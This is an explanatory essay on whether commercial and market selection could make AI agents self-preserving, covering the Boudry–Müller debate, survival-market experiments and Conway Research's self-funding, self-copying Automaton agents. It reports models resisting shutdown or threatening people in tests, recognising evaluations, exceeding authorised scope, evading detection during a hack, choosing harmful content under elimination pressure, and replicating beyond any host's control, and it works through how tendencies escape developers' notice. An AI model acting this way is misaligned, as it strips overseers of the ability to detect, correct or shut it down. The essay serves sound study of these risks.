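The two sides also disagree about how closely AI development resembles an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version can do something useful and interesting. Boudry notes that humans chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents are picked to produce new versions. An agent in this system gains nothing by protecting its place in the archive, unless it finds a way to tamper with its score.

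### What breeders can see

In July 2026 Boudry published a shorter version of his case in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had also published *Evolvable AI*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because developers can judge a complex model only by what it does, and their tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Müller and colleagues added that usefulness trades off against controllability, which increases the risk.

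Boudry accepts that developers may have to choose models by outward behaviour, but notes that breeders chose dogs that way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is imperfect because a dog doesn't know which behaviour the breeder wants, whereas a capable model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but they worry that the behaviour could let evolution begin, because models that copied themselves with variation would no longer need a breeder.

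Part of the exchange is about what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, by which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Boudry replies that people have used the same principle to hold back nuclear power and useful crops. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think that regulators will struggle to apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it has measurable thresholds. They propose a risk assessment that covers both the model and the whole system around it.

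Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he thinks somebody will probably release one eventually. He and Müller's group expect that attempts to wipe out such agents would favour the ones hardest to catch, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI models helping to hunt the feral ones. A reader's comment on his essay adds that feral dogs, unlike wolves, keep many of the traits they were bred for and are more likely to lick people than bite them.

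### How often must somebody notice?

Attempts at control can have a similar effect while developers are still in charge, since they can select only against what somebody notices. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model has a tendency that raises the number of customers it keeps by 10 per cent, but the developer will withdraw the model if anyone notices the tendency. Let g be the gain, here 0.10, and let p be the chance that somebody notices in a given round of selection. Compared with a model that lacks the tendency, the model's average success is

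(1 + g)(1 − p)

The tendency spreads only if this is greater than 1, which means that

p < g / (1 + g)

With a gain of 10 per cent, the tendency dies out if testers, users or journalists notice it more than about 9 per cent of the time (0.10 / 1.10), even though it is good for business.

| Gain in customers kept | The tendency spreads if people notice it less often than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
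| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50.0% |

A tendency might escape notice because it is rare. If it appears in one conversation in 10,000, and the developer examines 1,000 test conversations before each release, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent, just above the limit for a gain of 10 per cent. But such a rare tendency could hardly bring a gain that large. A customer who has 100 conversations in a quarter has about a 1 per cent chance of meeting it. If 80 per cent of customers would have stayed anyway, and all the others who meet the tendency stay because of it, retention rises only from 80 to 80.2 per cent. That is a gain of 0.25 per cent, so the developer could stop the tendency from spreading by noticing it about once in 400 rounds.

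A tendency rare enough for testers to miss will usually be too rare to win a model many customers. Müller and colleagues' point about catastrophic failures still holds, because a rare failure can do great harm even if it never helped the model keep customers.

A model's tendency to keep itself running would be more effective if it looked like good service. Suppose a coding agent tends to write software that other models find hard to maintain. Switching would be expensive for the customer, who might notice only that the software was complicated. The developer would also have less reason to withdraw the model, because customers who can't easily leave are good for revenue. But the agent would gain the same commercial advantage whether it tangled the software as part of a plan to make itself indispensable or was just untidy. A self-preserving disposition has an advantage over untidiness only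 if it keeps more customers, and a plan may be easier to detect, since developers can often read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

The calculation gives an average over many lineages, so it is less informative when there are only a few. If a tendency brings a 10 per cent gain per round and somebody notices it in 5 per cent of rounds, it grows by 4.5 per cent a round on average. But in any one lineage with the tendency, there is about an even chance that somebody will notice it within 14 rounds. One discovery also affects other lineages, because developers may start testing all their models for a known problem, as OpenAI promised to do with flattery.

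Selection can also change how likely people are to notice a tendency. Suppose two models have tendencies that each bring a 10 per cent gain, but people notice one in 20 per cent of rounds and the other in only 5 per cent. The first tendency becomes 12 per cent less common each round, while the second becomes more common. A developer whose tests caught only the more obvious tendency would be selecting for the other one.

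### Surviving without trying to

Eric Drexler doubts that the usual ways of developing AI produce a basic drive to survive. In AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, he notes that organisms must stay alive to reproduce, and that everything else animals can do evolved because it helped their ancestors survive and have offspring. In AI development, training makes a model better at its tasks, and researchers keep the designs, data and methods that give good results, but neither process scores a model on its own continued existence.

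A developer's decision about whether to retire a model could be seen as a test of survival for the whole model, but a retired model can still have successors. The developer can train a new model on the retired model's outputs, or start from its stored weights, long after customers have stopped using it. Some of GPT-4o's manner could likewise persist in OpenAI's later models. Keeping an old model in service can even hinder succession, because it takes up chips that the developer could use to train a new one.

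Drexler thinks selection could have terrible results, but he worries more about AI systems that become very good at pleasing people in ways that harm them. Social media algorithms have already done damage by maximising engagement, even though they have no goals of their own.

Pressure to survive can also shape agents that don't know they could fail. In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues gave twenty agents an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for submitting any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt, and the researchers replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a rewritten copy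 of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

The researchers set up two markets. In one, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. A third condition had no payments, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
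|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes under random replacement were not statistically significant, but they suggest that the model rewriting the prompts may have tended to make them more careful. If so, the charge for tokens reversed that tendency. In eight of the ten runs with this charge, every agent in the final population descended from the same founder.

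At the start, an average agent in that market lost about 210 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, it lost about 60 and could last until the seventeenth. The agents had become much better at surviving, but none could have been trying to, because nobody told them about the charge or the threat of bankruptcy and they had no memory of earlier rounds. Their prompts had come to include instructions such as "Silence is mandatory", which stopped the agents from writing out their working and so made most of their answers wrong.

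This is strong evidence that we shouldn't infer that an agent wants to survive from its success at surviving. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if agents knew how close they were to bankruptcy, because Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately hid that information, so no agent could evolve a response to it.

### What developers select against

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters account of a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI held it back even though the company was falling short of its own financial projections that autumn and so had a strong commercial reason to release a better model.

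The tests are not evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra was trying to stay in service, which is different from exceeding an authorised scope. But a model that resisted replacement would also be exceeding its authority. A company that holds back a model for ignoring limits in its work has at least as much reason to hold back one that ignores a decision to retire it.

Shelving a model stops customers from selecting it, but the developer still decides what its successors inherit. For example, the developer can train a new model from the same base. The further training might remove the shelved model's fault or only make it harder to detect.

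Boudry is optimistic about such corrections. He says that when a model appears to deceive people, developers retrain it, which selects against deception in the next release. He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has encouraged companies to make models behave as people intend, and that newer models score better on tests of this. These scores are weaker evidence if models can learn to recognise the tests.

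Operators also have reasons not to want a self-preserving model. A business that rents a model through the API wants to be able to switch to a cheaper one, and an agent that argued against the switch would be a nuisance. Companion apps are a possible exception, because some customers may like a companion that seems to fear losing them. Even there, the operator profits only if the companion pleads with the customer to stay, and gains nothing if it pleads with the operator to keep the same model.

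### Why do some models resist shutdown in tests?

Researchers have sometimes seen models deceive or threaten people in invented scenarios where somebody plans to replace the models. Selection is only one possible explanation, and each of the main explanations leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Why a model would resist | What we should expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Earlier models that resisted had more successors | Resistance grows over the generations, especially where it has kept models in service |
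| Human writing | The model imitates people who want to live, or stories about rogue AI | Resistance appears more often when the test resembles such a story |
| The task | The model can't finish its work if somebody stops it | Resistance fades when stopping the model no longer endangers the task |

Selection is so far the least likely explanation for why some models try to keep themselves running. The behaviour can appear in models that customers have never used, and there is no sign that developers have preferred models that do this. A new model could have inherited the behaviour from earlier ones, but commercial chatbots have existed for only a few generations, so selection has had little time to act.

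Human writing explains many of the invented scenarios better. Boudry cites Séb Krier of Google, who argues that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will declare undying love in a romance. Drexler thinks models learn patterns of behaviour from people who value their lives and seek power. He expects such patterns to depend on context and to be easier to change than a basic drive. Imitation can still do damage if the model controls real software while it acts out the story.

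When an agent goes to extremes in an ordinary assignment, the task is a better explanation than self-preservation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay called this functional self-preservation, because the agents kept moving their operations to evade detection. But METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, investigated the attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them.

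If resistance to being stopped comes from the task, the market could still encourage it indirectly. Across the 1,751 agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, accuracy and token use were correlated at 0.82, so charging for tokens reduced accuracy as well. Persistence and resistance to interruption might be correlated in a similar way. Customers pay for agents that get round obstacles, and such an agent may treat a person who tries to stop it as an obstacle.

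An agent like this could resist interruption without caring how long it stayed in service. Drexler points out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often. Similarly, an agent that earns credit only for finishing its current task has a reason to resist being shut down halfway through, but no reason to object to being retired afterwards. The difference will matter less if agents work on tasks that last weeks or months, because developers will more often want to retire a model while some of its instances are still working.

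## What changes when an AI agent must pay for its own computing?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, agents went bankrupt without knowing that they could. Conway Research's *Automaton*, which the developer Sigil Wen released in February 2026, is software for an agent that checks its own balance, buys its own computing and stops when the money runs out. According to TBPN Digest (2026), Wen based it on the Game of Life, in which complex patterns arise from simple rules. Conway Research calls Automaton "the first AI that can earn its own existence".

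### How an Automaton runs

*Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) credits Wen's project with connecting components that already existed. On its first run, an Automaton creates a wallet on Ethereum, a public digital ledger where anyone with the right key can send and receive money. It then starts on a "genesis prompt", an instruction from the person who set it up. It rents a server from Conway Cloud, the project's own hosting service, and pays the same service to run models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It pays in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of an ordinary currency, so nobody has to open an account or approve each purchase.

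On each turn, the model receives the agent's history and current balance, chooses an action, such as running a program or registering a web address, and receives the result. Between turns, a background program called the "heartbeat" checks the balance on a schedule. The balance determines which of four tiers the agent is in.

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and wakes often |
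| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks |
| Critical | Runs as little as possible while it looks for any source of income |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

According to Conway Research, an Automaton with spare money can copy itself by renting another server, putting money in a new wallet and writing a genesis prompt for the child. The child must then earn enough to pay for its own computing. Parent and child both rent their models, so the child inherits text and money but no weights. This kind of copying may need very little intelligence. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that acquire servers and multiply, controlled only by inherited economic settings. Its tests used replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market.

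An Automaton can rewrite most of its own code, but not its "constitution". The first law forbids harm, and the second requires the agent to accept death rather than break the first. *Position*, a critique by the AI safety group COAI Research, argues that an agent clever enough to apply words like "harm" and "genuine value" can also interpret them in its own favour.

### What happened to such agents?

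There is no reliable public record of how many Automatons ran, what they sold or whether any covered its costs. Even if one ran for a long time, it may not have earned enough to pay for its computing, because its creator could add money with a command in the software.

The available evidence is mostly self-reported. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, posted under the name of an agent called Fortune Cat, claims that the agent has run for more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud and has about $7.61 in credits left. Even if that is accurate, the balance doesn't show how much of the money came from customers. A similar platform, build or die, claims in *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* that many of its agents earn money by selling small online services to people or other agents, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. One agent on that site, paid-apijj, had woken six times and had less than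 a day's money left.

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found little evidence in April that agents could support themselves for long, though they expect this to change soon. One of their examples is an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week. The $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post and doesn't subtract the agent's costs.

The best record comes from *OpenLife*, whose six agents had to pay for their own computing, as Automatons do. They had internet access and a fixed starting balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From 9 May 2026 the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day, which they called a basic income. On day 85, an agent named sami became the first to earn money outside an assigned task, making $5 when a stranger bought its book of essays.

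samiopenlife, a blog in sami's name, puts the accounts after 79 days at $2,370 spent and $50 earned, so income covered about 2 per cent of costs. That doesn't fit easily with a first sale on day 85, unless the $50 came from work the researchers had assigned. The blog describes one sales channel after another failing. A publishing platform suspended the account, a marketplace for agents rejected every bid, and another marketplace never produced any jobs.

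*OpenLife* attributes this to both the internet and the agents. Websites demand phone numbers and proof that the user is human, but the agents were also much worse at finding useful work than at doing assigned work. At first, sami also spent most of its daily budget waking every five minutes only to go back to sleep.

### How long would the money last?

An agent can fund itself, in Qu and colleagues' definition, if its expected income at least covers the cost of running the model, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Here is an example with invented figures. An agent starts with $300 and pays $24 a day for everything on that list. It attempts eight tasks a day, and customers pay $5 for each one that succeeds. If 30 per cent succeed, its balance changes each day by an average of

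8 × $5 × 0.30 − $24 = −$12

and the money lasts 25 days. To break even, the agent would have to succeed 60 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the agent economises as an Automaton does. When its balance falls to $100, it switches to a cheaper model that cuts the daily cost to $8 but halves the success rate.

| Agent | Daily cost | Success rate | Average daily income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
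| Strong model throughout | $24 | 30% | $12 | Runs out after 25 days |
| Cheaper model from $100 down | $24, then $8 | 30%, then 15% | $12, then $6 | Runs out after 67 days |
| Strong model, more successful | $24 | 60% | $24 | Breaks even on average |
| Strong model, most successful | $24 | 75% | $30 | Gains $6 a day |

Switching to the cheaper model more than doubles how long the agent lasts, but it still runs out of money because the model costs more than the agent earns. The agent that gains $6 a day would need 50 days to save $300 for a child agent.

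An agent that breaks even on average can still go broke through a run of bad luck. If tasks succeed or fail independently, a break-even agent with $100 has a more than 40 per cent chance of reaching zero within a year. With $300, the chance is about 2 per cent.

Reserves also mattered in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which models run simulated online shops. Three models always kept more than $15,000 in the bank and never came close to failing, but they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two biggest earners held the smallest average reserves of the fourteen models that never went bankrupt. Customers' payments took at least two weeks to reach the shops, and two runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any had arrived.

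The shops' bank accounts were overdrawn on 177 mornings in all. On 66 of them, the money to cover the shortfall was already in the shop's own sales wallet, and the model only had to transfer it.

### Agents that know they can fail

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made agents pay for every token they generated. Five small models each had a store of energy and could earn more by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, depending on difficulty. The cost of a call was

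C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of weights. Writing 4,000 tokens would cost a model of size 4 about 120 units and a model of size 9 about 180. An agent whose energy reached zero stopped, unless another agent donated some.

Hansen and colleagues gave the agents prompts that included these rules, made staying active their main motivation and listed their last ten results. In the competitive version, each agent also had to maximise its own energy. In the cooperative version, it had to maximise the energy of the whole group. Each version was run five times, with 30 rounds per run.

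| Model | Size | Energy earned per unit spent, competitive | Average rounds active, competitive | Average rounds active, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 1.39 | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 1.42 | 30.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.55 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 0.38 | 5.2 | 10.4 |

The larger models paid more per token and also generated more tokens, and they used up their money in every run. When Hansen and colleagues charged all the models the same price per token, none ran out, so the higher price was the main cause. But the larger models could foresee running out, so the result also shows that an agent can have all the information it needs about its own decline and still not cut its spending enough.

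Agents that know they might fail can also behave worse. In Sakib, Haque and colleagues' *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose internet memes to post and earned points for popularity. Some of the memes were hateful or spread false claims about real people. When the researchers told the models they had to reach a target to stay in the market, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 per cent, and the share of its harmful choices in which it mentioned the harm fell from 100 to 43 per cent.

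Choosing harmful memes didn't help the agents survive. The prompt warned that moderators might remove these memes, and that risk made their expected return lower in every case. The agents chose this way from the first round, so they hadn't learned the habit from experience. Sakib and colleagues think the models already associated edgy content with profit.

In further tests, the rule about elimination mattered more than the rewards or any threatening language. When three of the models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points on average. So a model doesn't need a stake of its own to behave this way when somebody might be eliminated. It may be following a familiar pattern of how desperate people act rather than protecting itself.

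In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) did not instruct their agents to survive. The agents used energy to move around a grid, and could share it with neighbours or kill them to take theirs. When energy was scarce, some agents put their own survival ahead of assigned tasks and attacked competitors. Changing "attack and kill" to milder words made little difference. But the prompt still described attacking as a way to get energy, so the models could have treated the simulation as a game in which players try to stay alive.

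### Does a self-funding agent maintain itself?

An Automaton checks its own balance and changes what it does as the balance falls, so it comes closer to adaptivity than a commercial lineage, which relies on people to notice and respond when it loses customers. Its activities also form a loop, because its work earns the money that buys the computing it needs to work. Jonas's point about organisms partly fits too, since an Automaton can replace its server, code and model and still be the same agent with the same wallet and history.

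However, a person decided that an agent should stop when its balance reaches zero. Conway Research says the rule "is not a punishment. It is physics", while COAI Research replies that it is a deliberately designed incentive. Each is partly right. Servers need electricity and somebody has to pay for it, but people decide who pays and how long to wait for the money. *OpenLife* gave its agents an allowance when the original balance proved too small. *E-Commerce Bench* closes a shop only after ten overdrawn mornings in a row, and *EcoGym* (2026), a simulation of freelance work, also ends a run if the freelancer's stress score gets too high.

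An enactivist needn't care who wrote the rule, though, since a bacterium didn't design its own swimming machinery either. A more serious difficulty is that an Automaton's parts can survive after the loop stops. A starved bacterium falls apart because nothing is repairing it. An Automaton with an empty wallet stops running, but its files stay intact for as long as somebody stores them, and a deposit could presumably start it again. The model it was renting keeps working for other customers.

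The agent also produces very little of itself. It writes some of its code and a file describing its identity, but people build and maintain the server and the model. In this respect it is further from self-production than a commercial lineage, whose models help write the code and training data for their successors.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) makes a more modest claim about a similar design. The software that governs a blockchain agent charges it for every cycle of activity and blocks the next one if its account is too low. The paper compares this to the spending half of a metabolism and says an agent that also earns what it spends is "not yet realised". As with the imagined "energy" score, the balance falls only because a rule lowers it. An Automaton is closer to a metabolism because its money buys computing that it uses.

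It is also doubtful whether staying in existence is the agent's own standard. In Hansen and colleagues' competitive version, no agent donated energy. When the prompt instead asked agents to maximise the group's energy, they gave energy away to restart others, and some ran out as a result. Sacrifice alone would not show that the standard comes from outside the agent, since animals also die for their offspring, but here changing one sentence in the prompt was enough to produce it.

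*OpenLife* made a similar change in the other direction. The researchers deleted an instruction in the original software against pursuing self-preservation and described the agents as artificial life. The agents then did much more without prompting, but the researchers had changed other things too, so they can't say how much of the increase came from the new wording.

An Automaton therefore regulates its spending, which a lineage of models doesn't do, but somebody else can rewrite the standard it follows. An enactivist who cares mainly about adaptive behaviour might see it as a first step towards an artificial agent with its own purposes. One who thinks purpose depends on a body that must keep rebuilding itself would see only a device that regulates its bank balance as a thermostat regulates temperature. The second view seems to describe existing agents better.

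### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project two days after Wen announced it. "Lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing," he wrote in a post that ForkLog reproduced. He thought that, for now, agents running on their own would produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems for people. According to Christopher, Buterin wants Ethereum to supply guardrails for AI. Christopher also reports that the software developer Nader Dabit defended the project as the kind of strange experiment that has often moved the field forward. Christopher would like to see more such experiments, in controlled settings.

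Buterin's prediction about slop has held up fairly well. The *OpenLife* agents began by posting in bulk, got little response, and had their work dismissed as slop. They then moved towards writing that only they could produce. Wen could reply that an agent that must earn money to keep running gets feedback from people whenever they decline to pay.

But a payment carries very little information. A customer may pay before finding out the work is bad, and the people the agent harms may not be customers. COAI Research adds that the buyers could increasingly be other agents, in which case earning money would no longer depend on serving people.

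The distance would be greatest for an agent that could also copy itself. Qu and colleagues point out that a self-funding agent on one server is still easy to stop, however much money it has, because the host can shut it down. If it could start new copies on other companies' servers faster than people removed them, no single host could stop it, and it would be feral in Boudry's sense. Qu and colleagues expect developers to keep a share of the first such agents' earnings. If developers do this through a shared wallet, they could still stop the copies from spreading by withdrawing the money.
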